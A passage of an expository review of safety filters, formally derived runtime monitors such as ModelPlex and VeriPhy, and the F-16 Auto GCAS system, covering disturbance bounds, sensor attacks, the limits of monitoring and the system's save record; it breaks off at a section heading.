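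Engineers can look for such cases in advance. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, calculates a reserve by subtracting the control the condition demands from the control available. For the vehicle that needed 1.2 m/s² of braking and had 1, the reserve would be −0.2. Engineers can also let the optimization break the condition by a small amount, called *slack*, and count how often this happens. The software keeps running, but the guarantee does not cover those steps. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution, so a filter does not entirely replace the fallback.

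### Estimating the disturbance in operation

A filter that ignores disturbances can be little better than no filter. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a robot dog walked a three-meter course with a slippery ramp that sloped to one side. With a filter that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the safe area. With a filter based on 5,000 steps of data from the same course, it succeeded in four of five runs. The second filter limits the probability of a violation but doesn't rule violations out.

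Filters can also use learned models. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a controller trained to balance a pole on a simulated cart. Without a filter, the controller broke the safety limit in 23 percent of time steps, and penalizing violations during training reduced this only to 21.8 percent. A robust filter with a learned model of the cart eliminated the violations, and the controller earned as much reward as before.

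A fixed bound has to cover the worst conditions the engineers expect, so several groups estimate the disturbance as it happens. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network that learned the effect of the wind during flight. The method kept a 38-gram quadrotor a safe distance from an obstacle in a wind of 18 kilometers per hour. *Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a quadrotor of the same weight and fans that blow at 7.62 meters per second, or about 27 kilometers per hour. It also bounds the network's error, calculating the bound ten times a second from roughly the last second of flight. The bound has a confidence level of 90 percent, so about one error in ten may exceed it even when the method works as intended. The network also needs at least 4.2 seconds of data before its first update.

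A sudden change is the hardest case. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) observe in *LBA-CBF* that standard robust adaptive filters narrow the range of conditions they treat as possible as data comes in, but do not widen it when conditions change. Their filter keeps a bank of candidate models, each with different values for quantities such as wind or payload. In every cycle, it checks how well each model would have predicted the last few movements, selects the best one and any that did almost as well, and chooses a command that is safe under all the selected models. The filter adapts closely to current conditions if it selects only the best model, and becomes a conventional robust filter if it selects them all.

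AL-Sunni and colleagues tested a safety filter on a simulated quadrotor carrying an unknown payload in winds that abruptly reversed. With this filter, the quadrotor reached its goal safely from every random starting point, while the other adaptive and robust filters succeeded in 0 to 88 percent of runs. Their software could compare as many as 250,000 models within the control loop. They also flew a small drone that suddenly released a swinging load, and drove a model race car over surfaces with different grip.

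The proof has three demanding conditions: at every moment, the bank must contain a model whose estimate of the vehicle's safety is no higher than the true value, the filter must have kept that model, and the optimization must have a solution. The only way to guarantee that the filter keeps the right model is to keep them all, which brings back the conservatism the filter was meant to avoid. AL-Sunni and colleagues therefore chose how many to keep by experiment.

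*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a filter that subtracts a margin from the predicted value of *h*. A statistical test uses data to certify whether the margin is large enough to cover the model's errors.

### Wrong measurements

So far, the filter has had the vehicle's exact position. If a distance reading of 8 meters could be half a meter too long, the vehicle has to be able to stop within 7.5 meters, which lowers its highest safe speed from 4 to 3.87 meters per second even without a push. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed filters that allow for such errors, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested them on a Segway with a stereo camera. The error can also change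 over time. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when a vehicle estimates its position by tracking its own motion, the estimate becomes less certain between satellite position updates.

Some filters use the estimated state and add a margin, while others require a command that is safe in every state the vehicle might be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared both approaches on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 runs at each error level.

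| Filter | Collisions or other violations at error level 0.1 | At error level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% |
| Large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% |
| Self-adjusting margin | 0% | 15.7% |
| Safe in every possible state | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case for motion, estimate for command | 0% | 0% |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% |

The three robust filters with fixed or self-adjusting margins showed no failures at the lower error level but failed at three times that error, so a test at the lower level alone would not have revealed those failures. The filter that required safety in every possible state never failed, but in 2 to 3 percent of runs the quadrotor did not reach its goal in time. If a vehicle may be slightly to the left or right of an obstacle's center, there may be no single steering direction that is safe from both positions. This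 filter also needed 45 milliseconds per step, compared with less than 3 for the others.

Rober and colleagues developed the last two filters in the table. The first assumes the worst about how the vehicle will move by itself but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimated position. This leaves a gap in the proof, which the software can check after it has chosen each command. The second trains a network to imitate the first filter's safety margin, then reduces that margin where simulated runs show room to spare, and it has no formal guarantee. The researchers tested the learned filter on a real robot dog that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent. They also added a deliberate 15-centimeter position error and set the error bound to cover both errors. The learned filter avoided every collision in ten trials, while an ordinary filter did so in seven.

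An attacker can choose the most damaging error within a bound. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second while a neural network estimated its position from camera images. An attacker could change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Verification software calculated all the positions the unaltered image could have implied, and the safety filter then chose its command assuming the worst possible disturbance at every moment. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway under an attack that otherwise drove it off.

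In another simulation, doubling the strength of the attack left one earlier measurement-robust filter unable to find a solution, and two others could guarantee only that the system would stay in a set larger than the safe one. GUARDIAN still worked, but its proof covers only systems with a single control input or systems that engineers can split into single-input parts. Its preparation time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

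*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the number of sensors under attack, but not on the size of their false readings. The paper's drone had eight measurements, two each of its position and speed in each of two directions. The filter leaves out each measurement in turn, calculates where the drone could be if the other seven were correct, and discards any answer that ordinary noise cannot explain. The command must be safe for all the remaining positions. The method requires *sparse observability*, which means the remaining measurements still determine the state, whichever one the filter removes. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gave a similar guarantee for sensors without noise.

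In test flights inside a six-meter square, the drone with an ordinary filter left the permitted area when an attacker froze one position reading, reduced it to a quarter or shifted it by 1.5 meters. The secure filter brought it back each time. But the second set of measurements was a software copy of the first, so the tests did not show how two real sensors that drift independently would behave. Tan and colleagues also found it hard to verify in general that the optimization always has a solution. When it had none, their drone received a command to stop moving, which a fixed-wing aircraft could not do in flight.

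### Does an enemy have a bound?

Critics can object that all these guarantees depend on a disturbance bound that an intelligent enemy has no reason to stay within. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes robust barrier functions as suitable when a disturbance has a limited range that engineers can estimate closely. Years of wind records may provide such an estimate for gusts, but not for an opponent who can use a stronger fan. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a filter that works without a known bound. Its proof still assumes that a bound exists, and the vehicle still cannot brake harder than 1 m/s².

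The best reply is that physics limits some of what an enemy can do. Changing a 1,000-kilogram vehicle's acceleration by 0.2 m/s² takes a force of 200 newtons, sustained for the four and a half seconds of the stop. One strong person could manage that, but a change of 0.8 m/s² would take four times the force and probably a machine. A force also takes time to build up, and Fikri's filter uses a limit on how fast the disturbance can change. Engineers can justify such bounds if they know what equipment the enemy has and how close it can get.

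The reply is much weaker for false information. An attacker who can change a distance reading from 30 to 31 meters can usually change it to 60 just as easily, and physics does not set the pixel limit that GUARDIAN assumes. A limit on the number of corrupted sensors is easier to justify, but only if breaking into one sensor does not help the attacker break into another.

If the filter estimates the bound during operation, an opponent could also push gently until the estimate is small and the vehicle has sped up accordingly, then push hard. AL-Sunni and colleagues' filter would detect the change because it discards old data, but only after taking new measurements. By then, it may be too late to stop a vehicle already travelling at the highest speed the old bound allowed.

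## How can a monitor check that a proof's model still holds?

A push stronger than the disturbance bound invalidates a safety proof, but it also changes the vehicle's motion, which sensors can measure. A *model-compliance monitor* compares each new measurement with what the proof's model allows. If a measurement doesn't fit the model, the proof no longer covers the vehicle, and the fallback takes over.

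Suppose the vehicle 8 meters from the obstacle is braking fully from 3.5 meters per second. Its brakes deliver 1 m/s², and the model allows for a push of up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. Under the model, its speed after half a second must be between 2.9 and 3.1 meters per second. If the sensor reads 3.4, at least one assumption has failed. The brakes may be weaker than assumed, the push may be stronger, or the sensor may be wrong.

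An engineer who writes a monitor's check by hand can easily leave out something the proof depends on. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) instead derive the check from the proved model, along with a second proof that a vehicle is safe if it passes the check at every step.

### Writing and proving the model

Mitsch and Platzer use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language that covers both the separate decisions of a computer and the continuous motion of a machine. In this language, the braking vehicle looks like this:

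(u := ∗; ?safe(u); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = u + w, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 0.5, v ≥ 0})∗

The controller picks any acceleration *u* that passes a safety test, and it resets a clock *t*. The distance *d* and speed *v* then follow the equations of motion for at most half a second, with a push *w* between −0.2 and 0.2. The final star means the cycle can repeat any number of times. The model does not specify how the controller chooses *u*.

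The safety claim is

v² ≤ 1.6d → [vehicle] d ≥ 0,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the vehicle starts in the safe set, it never reaches the obstacle. Engineers prove such claims in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover. They usually supply an *invariant*, a condition that every cycle preserves, which here is v² ≤ 1.6d. The software then has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, survives each cycle and rules out a collision.

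The part of the prover KeYmaera X that must be correct for its proofs to be trustworthy has fewer than 2,000 lines of code (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Researchers have used KeYmaera X on ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

A proof of this kind is still only about equations. Platzer points out that renaming the file "bouncing-ball.kyx" to "car.kyx" and proving it would not make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for balls because it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce, so a monitor derived from it would reject every real ball.

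### Deriving the check

The derivation starts with a formula that is true when at least one run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones:

⟨vehicle⟩(d = d⁺, v = v⁺, t = t⁺).

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run", and the plus signs mark new values. KeYmaera X cannot prove this formula for all values, because many pairs of measurements do not fit the model. It can simplify it, though. It reduces the loop to a single cycle, solves the equations of motion and eliminates unknown quantities such as the push. The arithmetic that remains unproved is the monitor. For full braking, it includes the condition

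v − 1.2t⁺ ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 0.8t⁺,

which gives the range from 2.9 to 3.1 meters per second after half a second. It also requires the vehicle to have moved between 1.60 and 1.65 meters closer to the obstacle.

This check is sufficient because, if every pair of consecutive measurements passes, the pairs join into one run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run. The reasoning that takes the most computation is done before the vehicle moves. During driving, the computer only evaluates a formula on the measurements, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

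Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for several systems that researchers had already proved safe. On a 2.4-gigahertz processor, the prover KeYmaera X took about 2 seconds to derive a check on the commands of a speed-limit controller, 3 seconds for cruise control and 23 seconds for a robot that avoids obstacles. The resulting formulas contained 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operators. Checks that also covered the physics were much larger, with 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for the speed-limit system. Deriving them took hundreds of manual steps in an older version of the prover.

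### Three monitors and what they trigger

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different points in the control cycle.

| Monitor | What it checks | Braking example at 8 m and 3.5 m/s | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Whether the last step fits the model | After 0.5 s of full braking, the speed is 2.9 to 3.1 m/s | The fallback starts |
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the new command | The command brakes by at least 0.84 m/s² | A safe command replaces it |
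| Prediction monitor | Whether the next cycle stays safe if the physics deviates by a stated extra amount | With a push of up to 0.4 m/s², the speed is at most 3.48 m/s | The fallback takes over before the command acts |

The controller monitor, like the Simplex test, stops a bad command before it has any physical effect. The model monitor, however, examines motion that has already happened. Engineers can also take frequent alarms from it as a sign that their model needs revising.

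The prediction monitor leaves a margin for this delay. In the example, it allows for a push of 0.4 m/s² during one half-second cycle, which lowers the highest safe speed at 8 meters from 3.58 to 3.48 m/s. Allowing for that push during the whole stop would lower it to 3.10 m/s. The smaller reduction is enough only if the push falls back to 0.2 m/s² or less before the next cycle.

Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated the first two monitors on a simulated water tank with a controller that ran every two seconds. At four seconds, the controller monitor rejected an inflow that would have overfilled the tank, and the fallback drained it. At twelve seconds, an unexpected inflow began. The controller's commands were still correct, so a monitor that checked only the controller would have missed it. The model monitor detected it at fourteen seconds, and the inflow was small enough that the fallback could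 still prevent an overflow.

### Noisy sensors and slow drift

Real sensors never match a model exactly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with a known maximum error. Its monitor passes two consecutive readings if the model allows some pair of true values within that error of the readings.

If the vehicle's speed sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 meters per second, a reading of 3.5 means a true speed between 3.4 and 3.6. After half a second of full braking, the true speed should be between 2.8 and 3.2, so the next reading may be from 2.7 to 3.3. A reading of 3.4 still raises the alarm.

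However, this tolerance can cause the monitor to miss a slow drift. Suppose the readings fall from 3.5 to 3.3, then to 3.1. The vehicle seems to be slowing by only 0.4 m/s², half the smallest deceleration in the model, but each pair of readings passes because the monitor compares each reading only with the one before it. A controller that relied on this check would have to plan as if its brakes slowed it by only 0.4 m/s², which would reduce its highest safe speed at 8 meters to about 2.5 meters per second.

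A *rolling estimator* solves this problem by keeping track of which true values the earlier readings have ruled out. The readings of 3.5 and 3.3 are both possible only if the true speed was exactly 3.2 at the second reading. The third reading can then be at most 2.9, so a reading of 3.1 raises the alarm.

In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft avoids another whose constant speed it can measure only to within 0.1 units. The pairwise check missed two steps of drift and reacted at the third. In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With a noisy level sensor in the water tank, the monitor should have raised an alarm on 6 or 7 percent of the steps it passed.

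Measurements from neural networks are harder to handle because their errors may have no known maximum. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that sensor noise and incomplete observation carry into the scene description that planners and monitors use. It proposes that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact. Engineers also use statistical monitors for perception because no simple equation of motion predicts the next camera image.

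### From the formula to machine code

A correct formula can still fail on a real computer, which rounds numbers and may run a faulty translation of the formula. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of proofs from the model in KeYmaera X to machine code, which is produced by a verified compiler, CakeML. Their software replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers that is certain to contain it. If the intervals are too wide to show whether a command is safe, the program uses the fallback.

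The chain still depends on several unverified assumptions. For example, the sensor and motor drivers must be correct, and the primary controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory, which requires separate protection.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor that could be wrong by 3 centimeters. The robot drove at up to 25 centimeters per second toward an obstacle 75 centimeters away. Its control cycle took up to 0.22 seconds, so it needed at least 5.5 centimeters of clearance to keep driving at full speed. One of the two primary controllers deliberately sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimeters from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimeters from it.

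To check the robot's motion, the monitor tested only whether the robot still had enough room for the rest of the cycle, because requiring the exact predicted position would have caused false alarms from ordinary sensor noise. The safety proof requires no more than this, but a deviation can go unnoticed while the robot has plenty of room.

VeriPhy replaces an unsafe command with a verified one, but if the physics departs from the model, it stops the control loop, reports an error and hands over to unverified recovery software. Bohrer and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee the fallback's safety once the physical assumptions fail.

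They also generated monitors for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to robots that steer between waypoints, and proved that the robots make progress as well as stay safe. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes later work that uses hybrid games to support a wider range of models.

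### Monitoring a learned controller

The controller monitor needs only the values before and after the primary controller acts, so it can treat a neural network as a black box. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), the proved model permits a range of accelerations, and a network can learn to balance braking against other goals within that range. Platzer describes similar monitors for controllers that learn by trial and error, and a method for steering the system back toward well-modeled conditions after it leaves them.

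*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives a particularly simple monitor for a car that can set its velocity directly. If *p* is the car's position, v⁺ its new velocity and *T* the time until the next decision, the main condition is

p + Tv⁺ > 0.

The car may choose any velocity that will not take it to position zero before it can decide again.

This formula is correct for its model but would be dangerous on the braking vehicle. If the vehicle had 2 meters left and was moving at 3.5 meters per second, the monitor would let it hold its speed, because it would travel only 1.75 meters in half a second. But the vehicle needs more than 6 meters to stop, unlike the car in the model, which can stop instantly.

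### What the monitor can miss

The first limit is that the alarm can come too late. If a reading of 3.4 meters per second is correct, the vehicle has been slowing by only about 0.2 m/s². Starting from 8 meters, it would have left the safe set after about 0.13 seconds, well before the half-second check. When the alarm comes, it has less than 6.3 meters left, but stopping could take 7.2 meters even if the push immediately returned to within its bound.

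Mitsch and Platzer's proof of recovery has the same limit. It guarantees safety after a model violation only if the fallback acts from the start of the step in which the violation occurs, but the monitor detects it at the end of that step. The prediction monitor accounts for this delay when deviations stay within its bound. If deviations are unlimited, Mitsch and Platzer say, no controller can make the system safe.

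An alarm is more useful when there is still room to act on it. If the vehicle starts braking 20 meters from the obstacle and its brakes are equally weak, the model monitor raises the alarm after half a second. A monitor that only checked whether the vehicle was in the safe set would react five seconds later, with just 3.5 meters left.

Even an early alarm does not help if the fallback depends on the assumption that failed. The vehicle is already braking fully, so switching to a fallback that brakes fully changes nothing. With such weak brakes, it would hit the obstacle even from 20 meters. A second brake or room to swerve might prevent the collision, but the reading doesn't identify the cause. If the tires have lost their grip, swerving may fail too, and if the speed sensor is wrong, the brakes may be working normally.

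The monitor also checks only the quantities in the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that quantities irrelevant to the model and its safety rule can change without affecting the guarantee. Temperature is one such quantity in the water tank, so the monitor would accept boiling water as long as the level was right. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle from the side, the vehicle's speed and its distance to the original obstacle still match the model, so the monitor raises no alarm.

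False readings are a problem for the same reason. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensor errors stay within a known limit and leave faults to *sensor fusion*, which combines several sensors to detect and correct bad values. The monitor can catch crude manipulation. If an attacker freezes the speed reading at 3.5 while the vehicle brakes, or makes the distance jump from 8 to 16 meters, the next check fails.

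A constant error is harder to detect. The equations describe how the distance changes, so readings that are always 2 meters too long still fit them. A vehicle 8 meters from the obstacle would act as if it had 10 meters left and could be traveling at 4 meters per second. With the largest permitted push, it would hit the obstacle at about 1.8 meters per second, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

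An attacker who controls both sensors can fake an entire stop. Readings of 3.0 meters per second and 6.375 meters after half a second match perfect braking, even if the vehicle is actually accelerating. The attacker can keep this up until the collision, and only a sensor outside the attacker's control could contradict the readings.

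## How does Auto GCAS work, and what is its record?

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the student pilot over Arizona, has flown on U.S. Air Force F-16s since 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, the Air Force's term for accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

### From the map to the pull-up

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital elevation map. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks the jet's own motion, locate the aircraft on that map. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the software then draws a two-dimensional profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover at that moment.

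Fabara explained in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012) that the recovery starts when this predicted path touches the terrain profile. Just before that, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. When the recovery starts, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear of the terrain. The pilot then regains control, and can also end the maneuver at any time.

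Earlier systems used altitude as the trigger, which works badly for a fighter. If a jet dives at an angle γ and pulls up at *n* g while holding a constant speed *V*, the height it loses before it is level is

(V²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 800 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour), a 5 g pull-up takes about 650 feet from a 30-degree dive and about 2,340 feet from a 60-degree dive. If the jet is upside down, it has to roll upright first, and in the steeper dive every second of rolling costs almost 700 feet more. A fixed trigger at 1,000 feet would be much too late for the steep dive, yet it would also interrupt ordinary low-level flying. Even so, the F-22 program chose a preset altitude. It kept the automatic maneuver but dropped the terrain scan.

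### Collision avoidance comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, which Shapiro sets out in *Point of Recovery*:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the jet lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, maneuver in air combat and keep close formation without setting it off.
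3. Prevent collisions.

This order of priorities is unusual for a safety system. In a Simplex proof, staying in the safe set takes priority over the primary controller's commands, but in Auto GCAS it ranks below letting the pilot work without interference.

The first requirement limits the strength of the recovery. An F-16 can pull harder than 5 g. The first pilot the system saved joined in the recovery and reached 7 g, and the jet recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than it would have under automatic control alone. In the 60-degree dive above, pulling 7 g instead of 5 would save about 750 feet of altitude, but an automatic pull that strong would bring the aircraft and the pilot closer to their limits.

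The second requirement means the recovery has to start late, after a pilot would normally have pulled up. Burns's team set the trigger at 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time, the time left to start a recovery that would still work. In the 60-degree dive, the jet falls about 170 to 550 feet in that time. Errors in the map, the position and the predicted path have to fit within this margin plus any altitude buffer the engineers add.

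Some collisions may therefore still happen. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) examines how to bring the system to light civil aircraft. It describes the third requirement as a matter of statistical performance and acknowledges that an acceptable failure rate is hard to set. It classes an unwanted pull-up as a nuisance if it comes too early but needs no response from the pilot, and as a violation of the first requirement if it creates a risk of collision where none existed.

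### Three decades of development

Shapiro traces Auto GCAS to five computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory in the 1980s. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because accident data seemed to weaken the case for it. The US and Sweden continued testing it together later in the decade, and *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) names the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39 as aircraft that might use it. According to *F-16 Reference*, the joint team flew 29 flights and more than 350 test maneuvers in the fall of 1998, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides.

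In 2003 the Air Force asked Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, to review the program. Mapes found that the earlier analysis had counted accidents but not flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

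Engineers had put six manual warning systems on the F-16, but Burns said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond to any warning. Hobbs and colleagues report that in the 2016 emergency over Arizona, the warning "altitude, altitude" sounded in the cockpit at about 11,000 feet and "pull up" at about 8,000, but the student could not respond to either.

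Serious work on an operational version began in 2007. The Air Force started installing Auto GCAS in September 2014 on newer F-16s, the Block 40 and 50 series, whose digital flight computers needed only new software. Older F-16s had analog computers and needed new processor cards first. The F-35 received the system in 2019, although Mönch reports that it was originally planned for about 2026.

Auto GCAS made its first save in November 2014, when it pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack. It saved a second pilot over the Mediterranean less than two months later. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean had known both, and wrote that introducing Auto GCAS earlier might have prevented their crashes.

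### Flight tests instead of proofs

The published evidence for Auto GCAS comes from flight tests. Neither Shapiro nor Fabara reports a formal proof for any part of the system, including the path prediction, the trigger and the pull-up. The designers of the systems in the last three sections, by contrast, start from a model and prove that the fallback works. A proof about Auto GCAS would still have to assume a correct map, an accurate position and a jet that responds as modeled.

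Test crews repeated the flight paths of typical F-16 accidents and also flew low over the desert to see whether the system would activate without cause. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. Shapiro reports 1,670 recoveries in 103 flights, with no failures. If real emergencies resemble the tests, this record supports 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail.

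The tests provide much weaker evidence for the first requirement, that the system do no harm. A harmful pull-up could happen at any time in normal flight, so flight hours matter more than the number of recoveries. Even if none occurred in 141 hours, the same statistical reasoning would show only that such events happen less often than about once every 47 hours. Confidence that the system does no harm has to come from the limits on the maneuver, the pilot's override and years of service on more than 600 aircraft.

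In a smaller trial, LeClair and colleagues tested a civil version on a light aircraft for 61.3 flight hours. The system avoided the ground in recreations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the team also found critical deficiencies in the NASA software it used. Certified civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they need more height to recover from a dive. A 2 g pull-up from a 30-degree dive takes almost four times as much height as a 5 g pull-up at the same speed. A civil system therefore benefits from having several escape paths to choose from.

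### How many pilots has it saved?

Auto GCAS had saved two pilots by early 2015 and four by May 2016. The total had reached 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The Air Force's 2022 figure was 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

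The latest count, in *Auto GCAS* by the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, is 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated these figures as a minimum in December 2026. They may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's text still describes the 2019 installation on the F-35 as a future event, and the F-16 total is the same as in 2022.

Fabara reports that before the system existed, the Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions with 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 collisions a year. A comparable figure for the years since 2014 is harder to find. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, say it significantly reduced the rate on fighters, but their summary gives no number. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, told Wetsig that it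 had "essentially solved" ground collisions on the newer F-16s.

The save count is at least plausible. Twelve F-16s in about eight years is 1.5 a year, which is below the old collision rate for the whole F-16 fleet. A count well above that rate would have suggested that the Air Force was classifying harmless events as saves. The comparison is rough because the fleet's size and the amount of flying have changed. The saves have also come faster than the forecast Fabara reported in 2012, which was 10 people and 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining life.

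The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98 percent is the developer's estimate of what the system can do. Measuring it in service would require counting the equipped jets that still hit the ground.

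Some saves are more convincing than others. The evidence in the Arizona case is very strong. At first, the instructor did not know whether the student had woken up in time or the system had taken over, and only the head-up display recording settled it. According to Shapiro, the student was less than four seconds from death. The Aviationist reports that a pilot who passes out under high g is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. It is harder to be certain when the pilot is awake. The pilot in the first save helped with the recovery, and nobody can know whether that pilot would have reacted in time without the system. The system triggers so late that a timely reaction is unlikely, but the operators and the maker decide what counts as a save, and both have an interest in a high number.

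There is no control group either. The Air Force did not assign the system to jets at random, and aircraft without it differ in age, equipment and missions. The best indirect evidence is the failure of the six warning systems, which addressed the same danger on the same type of aircraft but left the pilot in control. Measuring the effect would require published figures for ground collisions per flight hour in equipped and unequipped F-16s. Mapes also had to supply flight hours as the denominator in 2003.

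Two F-16 crashes in 2023 point to a possible weakness in Auto GCAS. In May, a partial loss of electrical power disrupted a pilot's flight instruments. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the second crash, in December near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, to the failure of the jet's combined GPS and inertial navigation unit, which left the pilot without the main flight and navigation instruments in bad weather.

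These causes do not show whether Auto GCAS was working in either jet. But it needs GPS and inertial data to predict the jet's path, so a single fault could both disorient the pilot and disable the system that protects a disoriented pilot.

### New users in 2026

The U.S. Navy was much slower than the Air Force to adopt automatic recovery. Its Super Hornets warned pilots about terrain but could not recover automatically. After a House defense bill for fiscal 2019 called for that capability, the program manager, Captain David Kindley, told Defense Daily that installing it would not be difficult but testing it could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

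Little happened for years. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, the electronic-warfare version of the Super Hornet, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy then requested $18 million for fiscal 2026 and acknowledged that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the Navy was about to start fitting the system to both aircraft.

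Older Hornets are getting a separate system that adds automatic recovery to their existing terrain warnings. The Marine Corps pushed for it after seeing the F-16 saves, according to Naval Aviation News (2026).

Israel's F-16s will soon receive Auto GCAS under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announced this at a defense technology conference, according to a December 2 report by the news site NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

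Taiwan approved the system in 2019 but was still waiting for it when one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026. Its air force then asked the U.S. Air Force chief of staff to speed up the work, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Like the older American F-16s, these jets have analog flight computers that engineers must convert before installing the system. The United States released the new flight software for testing in July 2026, and Taiwan now expects to finish the installation at the end of 2028, two years later than planned.

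## Why do operators switch safety layers off?

Operators often switch a safety layer off because it interrupts them when nothing is wrong. Pilots ignored or turned off the F-16's six earlier ground-warning systems, and the accident rate did not change. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues), a Pentagon safety council then concluded that fighters could meet this goal only with automatic recovery.

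Better warnings would not have solved the problem, because a warning that leaves pilots enough time to react is always a nuisance. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds after a warning to begin a proper recovery reliably, but pilots find an intervention too early if it comes more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still work. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can start later than a warning would have to.

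### The nuisance budget

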